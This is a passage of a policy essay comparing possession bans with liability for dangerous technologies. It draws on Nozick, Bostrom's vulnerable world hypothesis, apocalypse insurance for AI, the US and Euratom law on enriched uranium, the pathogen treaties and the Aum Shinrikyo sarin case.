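Nozick's most original argument is about fear. If you heard that somebody slipped outside a house, broke his arm and won $2,000 in court, you might think he did rather well. But if a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid. By contrast, few people would be frightened to learn that somebody may take their car next month and fully compensate them for it. Nozick thinks frightening acts are a public matter because they scare many people who never become victims, and nobody compensates those people. Someone could offer to pay everyone he frightens, but hardly anyone could afford to.

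This helps with a problem for Weininger's suggestion that owning a nuclear bomb is like brandishing it, which is that a bomb nobody knows about can't frighten the neighbours. Nozick considers attackers who bribe their victims to keep quiet, and answers that people would still be afraid because they would know the system allowed such attacks. Similarly, if the law let anyone keep a nuclear bomb in a cellar, that permission would give people in every city reason to fear that a neighbour had one, even if most didn't.

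The argument from fear has two weaknesses here. First, Nozick admits that people who grew up surrounded by random attacks might get used to them, in which case fear wouldn't be a very deep explanation of the ban. Billions of people have lived within range of nuclear missiles for decades without being constantly afraid. Second, he says that an act must cross somebody's boundary before the question of forbidding it arises. Assault clearly does, but keeping a bomb does so only if putting people at risk counts as crossing their boundary, which Rothbard denies.

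Nozick argues that people who ban a risky activity must sometimes compensate those they stop, a condition that most supporters of bans leave out. His main case is private justice. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he thinks that people who enforce their own rights by their own methods put everyone nearby at enormous risk, so the dominant protection company in an area may forbid them to do so, but must compensate them. His simplest example is a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. The ban makes the others safer but puts him at a disadvantage, so they should make up for it, perhaps by helping with his taxi fares. They owe nothing to a man whom they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because that isn't a normal part of anyone's life.

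On this view, a private citizen who wants an atomic bomb is more like the roulette player and gets nothing. A company that has spent years building a laboratory is more like the driver, so a government that shuts it down should help with the loss. This seems fair, and owners are more likely to hand something over if they will be paid for it. Britain compensated the owners of the handguns it banned in 1997.

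Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution "radically mistaken" for risky acts that aren't aggressive, which would include peaceful possession. Warren argues that Nozick replaces absolute rights with restricted ones without saying so. If Warren is right, Nozick's argument won't persuade a strict follower of Rothbard, who can say that taking a man's property and then paying him for it is still taking it. But to be consistent, that follower must also let the man keep a bomb in his cellar, which is a serious drawback of the position.

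### Many careful owners

The points above concern a single owner, and one careful owner might not pose much risk. The risk seems greater when many people own the same kind of weapon or technology.

Suppose each owner has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance that he gets through the year safely is 1 − *p*. If there are *N* owners over *T* years, all of them have to get through every year, so the chance of no disaster is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* × *T* times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

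1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*).

Let *p* be 1 in 10,000 a year, which would make these owners very responsible people.

| Number of owners | Chance of a disaster in 10 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.99% |

None of the owners in the table is a maniac. To keep the ten-year risk at 1% with 1,000 owners, each owner's annual chance of causing a disaster would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. It's hard to see how a court could tell whether someone met that standard, since an owner at either level of risk would almost certainly die with a spotless record.

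The formula is correct only if the owners' risks are independent, meaning that a disaster caused by one owner doesn't change the chance that another will cause one. The risks wouldn't be independent if the owners all bought the same faulty lock, or if one explosion started a war in which other owners used their weapons. In the extreme case where either all the owners cause disasters or none do, the chance of any disaster in ten years is only 0.1%, however many owners there are, but if they did cause disasters, 1,000 owners would cause 1,000 at once.

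The table also assumes that every owner poses the same risk, which matters more for policy. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 owners are perfectly safe, and the last has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. The average risk is still 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 65%, about the same as before. But now the government could remove all the danger by finding one person. If officials can recognise him in advance, a licence with a background check is enough. A complete ban makes more sense if they can't, or if the risk comes from accidents that could happen to any owner.

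No one knows the real value of *p* for any of these technologies, and the 1 in 10,000 is made up. But the calculation shows that even if each owner is very unlikely to do any harm, a society of such owners can still be very likely to suffer a disaster. The same arithmetic applies to governments that own the weapon, though there are fewer of them.

### If atomic bombs were easy to make

The number of owners depends partly on how hard the weapon or technology is to make. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if it were easy. His vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nielsen (2023) discusses in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself.

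Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't watch their citizens closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something highly illegal. There is no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The threat of punishment won't deter those few, because they already accept a worse outcome than any court could impose.

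In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found a simple way to make a nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, and making the material for a bomb is still difficult. Nobody in the 1930s could have been sure that it would be, and Bostrom concludes that we were lucky that it was.

Nielsen gives some reasons to take this seriously. The energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy isn't what makes bombs expensive. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, where fire is almost unknown.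 Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they learned enough chemistry to start one, and then one fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations and offers this only as an illustration.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether such a discovery awaits us, and the hypothesis would be difficult to test without risking everyone's lives. A critic can fairly say that the mere possibility of such an invention is a poor reason to ban technology that already exists. But the thought experiment does show that the overt-act rule depends on weapons of mass destruction being hard to build. If anyone could build an atomic bomb in a kitchen, waiting for people to misuse one would mean losing cities regularly, and very few people would still support the rule.

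A possession ban would also work badly in that world. A government can keep real nuclear weapons out of private hands because the material is scarce and takes big industrial plants to make. If people could make them from ingredients found in every kitchen, the police would have to watch everyone at home. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor what they do. If the hypothesis is true, he calls for extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance.

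Critics find this appalling. Nielsen mentions the Stasi, the KGB and the purges, and says the names seem Orwellian. He notes that Bostrom treats the panopticon as an extreme measure, best considered when the hypothesis is very likely true and some catastrophic technology is about to arrive. Nielsen would be extremely hesitant to accept it. He wonders whether people could design surveillance that catches catastrophic plots while protecting liberty at least as well as today's arrangements do. He observes that Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi had about most East Germans, and has done him little harm. His experience with Apple is less reassuring about a government with the same information, because a government can also imprison people.

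So the surveillance objection is strong against a ban on things anyone can make at home and much weaker against a ban on plutonium. How intrusive a ban on AI would be depends on what it covers.

### Paying for the risk in advance

If liability fails because owners can't pay for the damage they cause, the law could require them to buy insurance, as an alternative to bans and surveillance. Suppose each of a hundred owners has a 1% chance of causing damage equal to ten times his wealth. On average, one of them will, and a common fund can cover the damage if each owner contributes a tenth of his wealth. Anyone who can't get insurance has to give up the technology, so insurers do some of the regulator's work by deciding who may own it.

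Punishing misuse afterwards fails if the disaster kills everyone. Ordinary insurance doesn't solve this, because an insurer could sell cover against the end of the world for almost nothing, knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. A 2023 proposal called "apocalypse insurance" would instead require AI companies to pay the people they put at risk before any disaster happens. The reasoning is that people may accept some sum for a risk to their lives, just as they might accept a small payment for letting planes fly over their houses. If a company can't afford to pay everyone, taking the risk anyway is a kind of theft.

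The proposal appeals to libertarians because no official has to decide that the technology is too dangerous. A company that is confident the technology is safe can pay and carry on. But the proposal's advocate doubts that anybody could run the scheme in practice, and supports an internationally enforced halt to AI development instead.

One critic roughly priced the risk that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. The estimate uses a 0.38% chance of that happening, which superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave in a forecasting exercise reported in 2023. It values the world at twenty years of economic output, or $2,000 trillion at about $100 trillion a year. Multiplying the two gives $7.6 trillion, which is then spread over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100.

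That forecast is old and doesn't account for anything that has happened in AI since. As the critic pointed out, the calculation also leaves out the value of human life. Shared among eight billion people, $100 billion is about $12 each per year. It is based on valuing the whole world at $250,000 per person. American regulators use a figure of roughly $10 million per life saved when deciding whether a safety rule is worthwhile. At that value, the same 0.38% risk would cost about $4 trillion a year, which no industry could pay. The scheme could therefore be a stiff tax or a complete ban, depending on the value chosen for a life.

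The probability is even harder to agree on. Motor insurers can estimate risk from past crashes, but there is no record of past extinctions. Ordinary insurance contracts tend to exclude wars and nuclear accidents for similar reasons. A small change in a very small probability would change the bill by billions. Under the critic's method, anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would also pay about $1 million a year, and it isn't clear how anyone could show that their chance was smaller.

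Some people also wouldn't accept the risk at any price. One critic said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but not for any amount if he already had $50 million. If the company needs everyone's agreement, a single rich person could stop it. Otherwise, somebody has to set a price on behalf of people who refuse, which looks a lot like regulation.

Another objection is that people can invent harms. If anyone who claims to be at risk can demand payment, a believer could demand it from his neighbour by saying that the neighbour's love life will provoke God to send a hurricane. Rothbard's worry about vitamins is similar. Supporters reply that courts can tell real causes from imaginary ones. Courts can do this for lead dust from a factory, because doctors can test the neighbours' blood, but it is harder for the dangers the scheme was meant to cover, which have never happened and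 which experts disagree about.

These objections also count against a possession ban, because a legislature that bans a technology has to judge an uncertain risk too. But it only has to decide whether the risk is too high, without putting an exact price on it as the insurance scheme requires. Legislators can be sure that private atomic bombs are too dangerous without having any idea whether the right premium is $10 billion or $10 trillion.

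### When a ban does better

A possession ban is likely to do better than liability if most of the following are true:

1. One use could cause more harm than the owner and his insurers could ever pay for.
2. Some likely owners don't care about punishment, or could expect to escape it.
3. The police would have too little time to step in between the first overt act and the harm.
4. Without a ban, enough people would own the thing for small risks to add up.
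5. Inspectors can find it without watching everybody.
6. Owners lose little that matters to them, or the government can compensate them.

A privately owned atomic bomb meets all six conditions. Cars meet the fourth and fifth, but people would lose far too much if cars were banned, so most countries rely on driving licences and compulsory insurance. A kitchen-made atomic bomb would meet every condition except the fifth, which is why Bostrom's world is so unpleasant. A deadly virus in a company freezer is dangerous enough to meet the first three, but it is easy to hide, and scientists may need it to develop a vaccine.

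A ban on enriched uranium would be easier to enforce than one on viruses, because enriched uranium is difficult to make and fairly difficult to hide. But power companies need it as reactor fuel, so a country that forbade them to have any would have to shut its reactors.

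## How the law controls enriched uranium

Private parties in the United States have been allowed to own enriched uranium since 1964, though people who want AI treated like nuclear technology often say otherwise. The law mostly licenses possession of uranium and outright bans only the weapon itself. American power companies own the fuel in their reactors and buy it from private factories, and one company runs two guarded plants that handle uranium enriched enough for a weapon.

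### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is mainly a mixture of two kinds of atom. About 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction in a power station or, at much higher purity, in a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which mostly hinders the reaction. Enriching uranium means removing uranium-238 to raise the share of uranium-235.

| Name | Share of uranium-235 | Main use |
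|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | Raw material for enrichment |
| Low-enriched uranium | Above 0.7% and below 20% | Power stations, which mostly use less than 5% |
| Highly enriched uranium | 20% or more | Submarine reactors and some research reactors |
| Weapons-grade uranium | Usually about 90% | Nuclear weapons |

The most important legal line is at 20% uranium-235, although bombs usually contain 90%, because most of the enrichment work is done by then. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove 825 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 175. To reach 20%, it removes another 140, which leaves 7 in 35. To reach weapons-grade, it removes only about 27 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235, and the effort isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but by the usual engineering measure about nine-tenths of the work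 is done at 20%.

If the law applied only from 90% enrichment, someone could stockpile uranium at 85% and quickly enrich it to weapons grade. The lower threshold gives inspectors time to notice and governments time to act, which Rothbard's rule about overt acts does not. Some people who want limits on AI training like this precedent because it controls a stage well before the dangerous one.

The danger of a stock of uranium depends on its quantity as well as its purity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, therefore defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, 75 kilograms if it is low-enriched, and 8 kilograms for plutonium, the other main bomb material. In power station fuel at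 4%, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 comes with about 1.8 tonnes of uranium-238, so a thief would need a truck to move it and an enrichment plant to make it usable in a bomb. Critics have long complained that the IAEA's figures are too high, because an experienced weapons programme can make a bomb with less.

### How private ownership returned

Congress first created a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the material in the country that could fuel a chain reaction, and barred anyone else from owning it. Hiroshima had been bombed only a year earlier, and legislators hoped to keep secret how to make the bomb. They fought hard over whether soldiers or civilians should run the monopoly, but hardly disputed the need for one. James Newman, who helped draft the Act, later called it an "island of socialism" in a free-enterprise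 economy.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, written by a group of American officials and advisers, considered how to stop other countries from building bombs. It concluded that inspectors would never reliably catch a government that ran its own enrichment plants and wanted to cheat. It proposed that an international authority own the dangerous plants everywhere, rather than just inspect them, so that anyone else found running one would obviously be breaking the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan that grew out of the report.

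By 1954 nuclear technology was no longer an American secret. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and both it and Britain were building nuclear power stations. President Eisenhower wanted American companies to build them too, partly with their own money. His opponents in Congress objected that taxpayers had spent billions on the technology and that the government was about to give it to a few large companies. They worried mostly about monopoly and electricity prices, not about terrorists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the Act also provided for compensating private owners of such material, much as Nozick later recommended.

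Congress ended the ownership rule ten years later. Johnson (1964) said in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* that the requirement was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and that the bill had complete bipartisan support. The new law covered "special nuclear material", the American legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. Companies could now buy their fuel, and from mid-1973 power companies had to, because the government wanted to stop leasing it. Companies could also buy natural uranium and pay the government to enrich it.

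Johnson promised the government would keep the control it needed. Section 20 of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved the Commission's existing powers to regulate the material for defence, health and safety. Another amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code, extended the government's programme of control to special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". Companies could now make or lose money on enriched uranium, but they still needed permission to possess it.

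Control worked badly at first. In the 1960s the Commission relied heavily on charging companies for any uranium they lost, which officials expected would make them careful. This form of liability had the weakness Shavell identified, because the price of lost bomb material is tiny compared with the harm it could do. In 1965, investigators at a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Much of it may have gone into waste or stuck to the pipes. Some officials suspected that it had gone to Israel, but nobody has proved either explanation.

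The missing uranium had been processed for government programmes, mostly while the law still required the government to own all of it. Legal ownership had not ensured that the material was tracked. Over the following decade, the Commission required better records and then fences, alarms and guards.

### What a private company may hold

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing in 1975. Its requirements get stricter as the material gets closer to a bomb.

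| Material or object | Rule for private parties | What the holder must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 kg of natural or depleted uranium | General licence, with no application | Limits on use, disposal and export |
| Low-enriched reactor fuel | Specific licence | Approval of the site and amount, accounting, inspection |
| 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Specific licence for the highest security category | Armed guards, vetted staff, much closer accounting |
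| Atomic weapon | Ban | No licence is available |

A general licence applies automatically to anyone who fits its terms. The one in the eCFR's *Small quantities of source material* lets companies, government agencies, and research, educational and medical institutions have up to 7 kilograms of natural or depleted uranium and thorium at a time, without background checks or guards. No more than 1.5 kilograms of this may be in a form that spreads easily, such as powder or gas. Holders may not abandon the material or give it to people as a treatment without specific permission, and they normally have 30 days to answer written questions from the NRC.

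Light regulation of small amounts of natural uranium is sensible, because 7 kilograms contains only about 50 grams of uranium-235, which nobody can separate without an enrichment plant. The main dangers are poisoning and contamination. Even so, the NRC used to know too little about where the material went. In 2013, its *Distribution of Source Material to Exempt Persons and to General Licensees* required initial distributors to get a specific licence and report the types and amounts they supply. Customers have very little paperwork under the rule because most of it falls on a few suppliers.

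A named company must apply for a licence to possess reactor fuel, and the licence specifies what it may have, how much, where, and for what purpose. Radiant Industries, a start-up that plans to sell one-megawatt reactors, applied for one in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), the licence would let Radiant receive and store fresh fuel and load it into larger blocks. Radiant would need separate permission to put fuel in a reactor or test a reactor. In late November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a favourable environmental review but had not granted the licence.

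A licensed fuel plant must measure the uranium that enters and leaves and regularly count its stock, so that a loss shows up as a discrepancy in its records. NRC inspectors can check those records against the uranium. Under *42 USC 2272*, anyone who wilfully holds special nuclear material or a reactor without a licence can go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum is life if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

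The NRC divides fuel plants into three security categories. To find out whether a plant belongs in Category I, the strictest, it calculates

formula grams = *U*₂₃₅ + 2.5 × (*U*₂₃₃ + *Pu*),

where *U*₂₃₅ is the weight in grams of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%, *U*₂₃₃ is the weight of uranium-233, and *Pu* is the weight of plutonium. Category I starts at 5,000 formula grams, which means 5 kilograms of uranium-235 or 2 kilograms of plutonium. That is well below the IAEA's significant quantities of 25 and 8 kilograms, so the strictest security applies before a plant has enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure.

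Three private plants that make ordinary low-enriched fuel are in Category III, the least strict category, according to NRC's *Fuel Fabrication*. The two Category I plants, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, are both owned by BWXT, a publicly traded company. The NRC licence for Erwin covers uranium enriched up to 100%, in amounts that are secret. The Lynchburg licence covers uranium of any enrichment, as well as uranium-233 and plutonium.

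The Erwin plant makes fuel material for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers and dilutes old highly enriched uranium for use in power stations. Category I plants must have armed guards who can fight off a raid, and the NRC tests the guards with mock attacks. Employees need government clearance to work with the material. Vetting and accounting are meant to stop a trusted employee from taking home a few grams at a time, which armed guards would do little to prevent.

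BWXT does make mistakes. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Fuel Cycle Facilities* lists an $87,500 penalty proposed against the company in August 2023, and another case in which inspectors cited a failure to prevent highly enriched uranium from building up in the cutting fluid of a band saw, where it could have started an accidental chain reaction. A penalty of that size will do little to deter a defence contractor, but the NRC can also suspend a licence, which would close the plant.

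BWXT also plans to build a plant in Erwin that would enrich uranium for the Navy, starting around 2035. So the government is prepared to have a private company make highly enriched uranium as well as handle it, although the government is the customer.

Weapons fall under a different kind of rule. The U.S. statute *42 USC 2122* makes it a crime to knowingly develop, make, acquire, possess or use any atomic weapon, except in the government's own programme. The law also applies abroad if the offender or victim is American. The sentence is 25 years to life in prison, and life is mandatory if the offender uses the weapon or threatens to.

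The atomic weapons ban lists "possess" separately from "possess and threaten to use", so someone who keeps a bomb in a cellar is guilty even if he never tells anyone about it. But the prosecution must prove that he acted knowingly, which is a stricter requirement than in some of the state possession laws that Dubber criticised.

### Public ownership in Europe

In the European Union, special fissile materials, which include enriched uranium and plutonium, belong to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) under the Euratom Treaty of 1957. A French or Swedish power company that pays for enriched fuel doesn't legally own it. But the company has an unlimited right to use and consume fuel that it has properly acquired, as long as it accepts Euratom's inspections and other rules.

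In practice, a European power company can do much the same things with its fuel as an American one. Both must get permission, account for their fuel and admit inspectors. The European system has additional penalties for serious violations. Euratom can put a company under outside management for up to four months or withdraw its nuclear material.

The comparison suggests that a government can control something without owning it. It also suggests that public ownership doesn't necessarily drive companies out, since Europe has had a large nuclear industry for decades. Euratom doesn't own material for defence, so it has no title to France's nuclear weapons.

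### Disputes over where the lines belong

The 20% line is becoming more controversial because many designers of small reactors want to use fuel enriched to just below it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) describes this fuel, high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. HALEU allows smaller reactors, but it is much closer to weapons-grade than ordinary fuel.

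In June 2024 five scientists, including Richard Garwin, who worked on the first hydrogen bomb, argued in the journal *Science* that high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) can be used directly in a nuclear weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) says their conclusion contradicts a widely held assumption. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, challenged the article in a letter to the journal.

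Jill Hruby, the official in charge of the American nuclear stockpile, didn't fully side with either group. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025), she replied to the scientists as her agency was planning to ask the National Academies for a study. She said that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. That is reasonable, but the legal categories are cruder, and the NRC expects to put several HALEU fuel plants in Category II. If the five scientists are right, some of those plants may need better protection than the category requires. Uranium has been under legal control for eighty years, and experts still disagree about whether its best-known enrichment threshold is in the right place.

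The government is also offering weapons-grade material to private companies. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that companies could apply for about 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium to turn into reactor fuel (World Nuclear News, *Oklo selected for US surplus plutonium programme*). In May 2026 it chose five companies to negotiate with, but the agreements weren't yet final (Acharya, 2026, *DOE chooses companies for possible use of plutonium to fuel nuclear reactors*). By the IAEA's measure, 20 tonnes is 2,500 significant quantities.

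Oklo, one of the five, says that a fuel shortage is holding back new reactors and that the plutonium would help until factories can make more fuel. Quartz (2026) reported that three Democratic members of Congress warned that the transfer would increase the risk of proliferation. Their worry is serious because plutonium needs no enrichment and the programme would move it from government stores to more places, often by road. The earlier plan to dilute up to 34 tonnes of plutonium and bury it in New Mexico would have produced no electricity, but it would have put the material out of reach.

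The NRC wants to speed up licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*, described a proposal in June to revise the rules for nuclear materials. It was still a proposal in late October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. How strictly licensing limits access to uranium depends on the license conditions, which officials can loosen without Congress voting to let more people have it.

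### Thefts, smuggling and A. Q. Khan

Countries report lost and stolen radioactive material to an IAEA database. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Of these, 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 1,120 had unclear intent, and 3,147 were probably innocent or merely careless. Countries reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports about earlier events.

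Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only about 14% of these incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Much of the rest involved radioactive sources from hospitals and factories, which thieves may take for the scrap metal. Power Technology reports that 12 of the 290 trafficking incidents up to 2019 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. The IAEA (2025) counted three probable trafficking cases in 2024. JAEA, the Japanese atomic energy agency, notes that none of the three involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

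Most seizures of weapons-usable material have been of a few grams. The last seizure of kilograms was in December 1994, when police in Prague found about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly a tenth of a significant quantity, in a car. Most traffickers seem to be amateurs looking for money, and some are swindlers selling material that isn't radioactive.

An earlier theft shows why the accounting matters. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a state-owned nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over several months. He took so little at a time that the losses fell within the amount the institute expected to waste, and nobody there noticed. The police caught him by accident when they arrested some neighbours he was travelling with.

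Records of reported thefts can't show how much material has been stolen unnoticed. Countries report voluntarily, and the IAEA says the number of successful sales is unknown. Transport looks like the weakest point, because about 400 of the 730 reported thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material happened during authorised shipments. In more than half of those cases, nobody has recovered the material. Most of it would be useless for a nuclear explosion, though some could contaminate a neighbourhood.

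The most damaging trade was in equipment and knowledge. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company connected with a European enrichment project. He went home with secret designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and ran the laboratory that enriched it for Pakistan's bomb. From the 1980s he and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also got drawings of a bomb. The network used workshops and middlemen in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia and a trading company in Dubai.

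In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president immediately pardoned him. Several of his suppliers went to prison in Europe, mostly for a few years or less, and some people who had made parts for the network had broken no law where they worked. National laws on uranium had left a large gap, which the UN Security Council tried to close in 2004 with Resolution 1540.

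Khan's network was as close as anyone has come to a private nuclear business, but it wasn't purely private. Khan ran a state laboratory, all his known customers were governments, and how much Pakistan's generals knew is still disputed. The case shows that uranium licences do little to stop someone who already knows how to enrich it and has a government's support.

### Law or technical difficulty

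No non-state actor is known to have built or acquired a nuclear bomb. It is tempting to credit the law, but bombs are also very hard to make. A group needs to get the material and then turn it into a weapon that works, so

chance of a bomb = chance of getting the material × chance of making it work.

If the law keeps the chance of stealing enriched uranium at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of then building a bomb with it is 1 in 10, the overall chance of a bomb is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is the same if the odds are reversed, with theft at 1 in 10 and building the bomb at 1 in 1,000. The absence of bombs so far therefore can't be used to determine which case is true.

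Enriching uranium is beyond most private groups. Libya's enrichment programme had oil money, state protection and deliveries from A. Q. Khan, but it never produced a working plant. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, looked into mining uranium in Australia in 1993, then gave up and made nerve gas instead. Even without licensing laws, people would probably not build enrichment plants at home.

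The law seems to do much more to prevent the theft of enriched uranium than to prevent people from enriching it themselves. Theft lets a group skip enrichment, the hardest step in making a bomb. Most seizures of kilogram quantities took place in the early 1990s, when controls broke down across the former Soviet Union. They became rare after governments, with a lot of American money, improved physical security and record-keeping. Nobody built a bomb even in the worst years, which suggests that getting enough material and finding people able to use it remained difficult, or that very few groups seriously tried.

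The two explanations also depend on each other. Guards and inspectors can cover every enrichment plant only because there are so few, unlike in Bostrom's "easy nukes" world. But the difficulty of enrichment alone doesn't protect the tonnes of highly enriched uranium that already exist. Without guards and accounting, a thief could steal material that took a state years to produce.

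## How the law controls pathogens, chemical agents and heavy weapons

Uranium is unusually easy to regulate because a single percentage shows how close a sample is to bomb material, and only a large industrial plant can raise that percentage. Most other things that can kill large numbers of people are harder to regulate. Anthrax bacteria live in soil in many countries, a trained person can grow a large stock from one vial, and laboratories need the bacteria to make vaccines. Chlorine's purity doesn't show whether someone plans to treat water or poison people with it. Waterworks use it by the tonne to make drinking water safe, and the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915.

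Legislators have therefore used other tests. A law can depend on a person's purpose for having an item, list specific items, or ban a type of weapon by its design.

### Banning by purpose

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill warned that governments are far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. But he also said that if people only ever used poison for murder, the state could rightly ban making or selling it. Since poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, he preferred warning labels and a register in which sellers recorded who bought what, and why.

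Mill's test for whether to ban a kind of object depends on all the ways people use it. The test supports banning private atomic bombs but not rat poison, even though a few people buy rat poison to commit murder. It is less helpful for a pathogen that most holders study but one wants to release.

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons apply a test to each holder, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Nobody may have an agent except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, traces the wording to a British draft of 1969, and it became the core of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The ban on biological agents is therefore "not absolute", as the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* puts it. A clinic may keep the tiny amounts of botulinum toxin that doctors inject to smooth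 wrinkles, but it would struggle to justify a large stock.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same criterion to toxic chemicals, so chlorine is lawful for treating water but counts as a chemical weapon when loaded into a shell. The criterion also covers agents invented after the treaties were written. Berman (2026) argues in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that the Biological Weapons Convention already applies to pathogens made from synthetic DNA, because a state's duties under it don't depend on how the agent was made.

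Congress turned the criterion into a possession offence in October 2001. A person can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly possessing a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned an attack. The offence excludes agents in their natural environment, because otherwise a landowner could be guilty because of a plague-infected rodent on their property.

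The government can also seize material without convicting anyone. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, officials can get a warrant to seize an agent that has no apparent peaceful justification, and they don't need a warrant in an emergency. The owner can get the agent back by showing that it is for a peaceful purpose and that the amount is reasonable for that purpose. Seizure is much milder than prison and suits cases in which someone has something dangerous but may mean no harm.

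Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept two vials of tissue from animals infected with anthrax after his professor told him to clear out a laboratory freezer. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003), prosecutors charged him with unjustified possession in July 2002. They argued that somebody could have grown anthrax from the tissue, while many scientists replied that researchers need collections of old samples. Whether his purpose was justified depended on what counts as normal scientific work. Foral avoided a trial by agreeing to community service.

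### A nerve gas factory and a burned thumb

In 1995 Japan had no law specifically against making or keeping sarin, a nerve gas. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had abandoned its pursuit of uranium, had built a sarin plant at a compound near Mount Fuji. Its members released the gas in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

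In late 1994, before the subway attack, police found chemical traces of sarin near the compound, and a newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day. But making sarin was not itself a crime, and the police were wary of raiding a registered religion. They did not search the compound until two days after the attack. Within weeks, parliament passed a law against making, possessing or releasing sarin and similar substances, and Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention that September.

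The Tokyo sarin attack is some of the best evidence for possession bans, because a ban would have given the police grounds for a search before anyone died there. It isn't conclusive, since the police already had a mass killing with sarin in Matsumoto to investigate, and even with a ban they could have searched the wrong place. They spent months suspecting a local man, partly because he kept photographic chemicals and pesticides at home, though the gas had left his own wife in a coma.

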